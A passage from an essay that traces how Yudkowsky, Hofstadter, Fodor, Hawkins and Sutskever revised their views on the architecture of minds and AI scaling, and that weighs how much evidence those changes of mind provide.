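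The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier pointed out that the AI systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 were hand-coded, each with its own architecture, whereas the book is about neural networks. She found it strange that his conclusions hadn't changed at all. Yarrow Bouchard, who has written posts sceptical of near-term AGI, took up the point on an online forum. She remembered Yudkowsky saying on Facebook in about 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI, and she couldn't find an explanation of why he had changed his mind.

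One participant quoted in reply the 2008 remark about a computer the size of the moon. Duncan Sabien works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's old institute) but said he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky. He argued that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been crucial, though he accepted that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about it had turned out wrong. He said that someone watching a person play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can be confident that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. Bouchard replied that nobody could show that every imaginable kind of AGI is dangerous without making some assumptions about how it works.

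In January 2026 Bouchard found the old Facebook comments and corrected her account. She wrote that she had misremembered important details and asked people to treat her recollections as unreliable, so her memory of what Yudkowsky said shouldn't count as evidence that he once preferred symbolic AI. The argument had also allowed for only two categories, deep learning and symbolic AI. Another participant pointed out that a person who doubts deep learning might favour evolutionary methods, probabilistic programs or several other approaches that aren't hand-written logic.

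Sabien's defence is about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and that argument may well depend little on architecture. The 2002 chapter was about how to build a mind, so architecture mattered a great deal there. If Yudkowsky's warnings never depended on a particular design, he could be right about the danger without being right about the five levels.

### Hofstadter's surprise

For most of his career, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, saw no reason why a computer couldn't rival human intelligence in principle, but he expected it to take hundreds of years. He had learned to program in about 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he came to think of AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave fluidly. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast interview, he told Kim how he had lost confidence in that timescale. Chess and Go programs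 had worried him, and then computers became better at translating, answering difficult questions and even writing poetry.

Language models made Douglas Hofstadter wonder whether the human mind was less "impenetrably complex" than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He was especially surprised that they are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from the first layer to the last, because he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network like that.

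His description is accurate for one token but incomplete for a whole answer, because the model adds each new token to the text and then runs the entire network again on the longer text. A model with 100 layers that writes 500 tokens can perform up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, an annotated transcript of the interview, made this point and then argued about how much it mattered. One compared the process to writing down your thoughts and rereading them, and thought that very little information got through each time. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. Another replied that each new run processes nearly all the same text as the last one, so it can recompute most of the earlier results.

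There is a loop after all, but it's very simple and takes a line or two of code. This supports Hofstadter's new suspicion about the learning procedure more than it undermines it, but it doesn't show that a mind is simple once it has finished learning.

Hofstadter reached some of his revised views by applying an old principle to new systems. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and he wondered why his own words had meaning when the program's didn't. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world, which the program's words never did. In 2023 he told Kim that newer systems increasingly passed this test, although he had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4). He therefore felt he had to accept that their writing had some meaning, and perhaps some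 thinking behind it.

Hofstadter publicly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he had private fears about AI long before he changed his mind in 2023. His former student Melanie Mitchell opens her 2019 book on AI with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where he told the company's researchers that he was terrified. By her account, he feared that creativity and emotion would turn out to be too easy to produce. He had evidently considered for years the possibility that minds were simple, and hated it.

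Hofstadter hasn't withdrawn his best-known idea, the strange loop. It comes from the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who used numbers to encode mathematical symbols and so constructed a statement about numbers that also means that the statement itself can't be proved. Hofstadter thinks a self arises in a similar way, when a brain made of lifeless molecules forms a model of itself. When Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked whether this solved the mind-body problem, Hofstadter said he believed his 2007 book contained the essence of the solution. He was also still frightened of AI. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", and a few years later he changed the date to 2093. He told Horgan he was now thinking of changing it to 2033.

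### Fodor and Hawkins

Jerry Fodor's attack on massive modularity in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) was consistent with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the book that made modules famous. The 1983 book limited modules to perception and language, and it ended pessimistically about whether cognitive science can explain how people arrive at their beliefs. In 2000 he was objecting to people who had extended his idea to the whole mind. Fodor died in 2017, before language models could bring distant pieces of knowledge to bear on a question, the ability he had considered so hard to explain.

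Jeff Hawkins, the Palm founder who later turned to neuroscience, moved towards a more complicated theory. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he took up Mountcastle's proposal of a uniform cortex. He thought the cortex recognises things through a hierarchy in which low regions detect simple features, higher regions combine them, and a region near the top represents the whole object.

Jeff Hawkins changed his view in 2016, when he was holding a coffee cup and asked himself how he could predict what his finger would feel if he moved it. The prediction depended on the finger's location relative to the cup. He concluded that this kind of location signal must exist even in the lower parts of the cortex, and in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he argued that each small column of cortex learns models of complete objects. The columns then combine their guesses, a process he calls voting. If one finger feels a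 smooth curve, the object could be a cup, a ball or a bottle. If another feels a handle, it could be a cup or a suitcase, so the columns settle on the cup, the only object that fits both.

In his revised theory, Hawkins put much more machinery inside each column and gave the levels above it less to do. He still thought one procedure, repeated about 150,000 times, explained the whole cortex. Because the genome has to describe a repeated part only once, his revision doesn't make the genetic instructions much longer. Neuroscientists haven't established that every column works this way, so his revision is better evidence of what a simple theory of the cortex failed to explain than of what the cortex does.

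### Sutskever and the limits of scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to persuade researchers that bigger networks would keep getting better. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform what AI could do.

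His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours. He also imagined two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he thought current models were like the first. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

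Sutskever has therefore moved away from scaling alone, but not towards a mind with many designed parts. He thinks people's ability to learn from so little data suggests some principle of machine learning, which he declined to describe. His view is fairly close to Byrnes's. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 fits his clarification that scaling wouldn't stall, although if gw's explanation is right, the fall also required two years of accumulated research.

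### How much a change of mind proves

Many of these people were reacting to the same event, so counting which way most of them moved would overstate the evidence. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a short learning procedure is enough for general intelligence, and thinks the success of language models is four times as likely if that is true. Her odds should then rise to four to one. If she also treated ten colleagues who had changed their minds because of language models as ten separate, equally strong observations, her odds would rise to about four million to one (4^11), even though she had learned nothing new about intelligence.

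Garfinkel made a related point when Branwen argued that many more people now shared Yudkowsky's worries. He described a hypothetical person who said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Most people raised their own estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, but those estimates stayed much closer to zero. This shift towards his view didn't show that he had ever had good enough reasons to say 50 per cent.

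What made a person change their mind matters more. Hawkins noticed something his theory couldn't explain, and anyone with a coffee cup can check whether it needs explaining. Hofstadter saw machines do things he had expected to take centuries, which is strong evidence against his forecast but weaker evidence about how a brain works. He also found the conclusion horrible, so he probably wasn't thinking wishfully, although fear can distort judgement too. Yudkowsky had no new data about minds when he stopped treating the human mind as his starting point. He had thought of a third example to set beside evolution and human intelligence, and it made him see that Gilliam's objection had been good all along.
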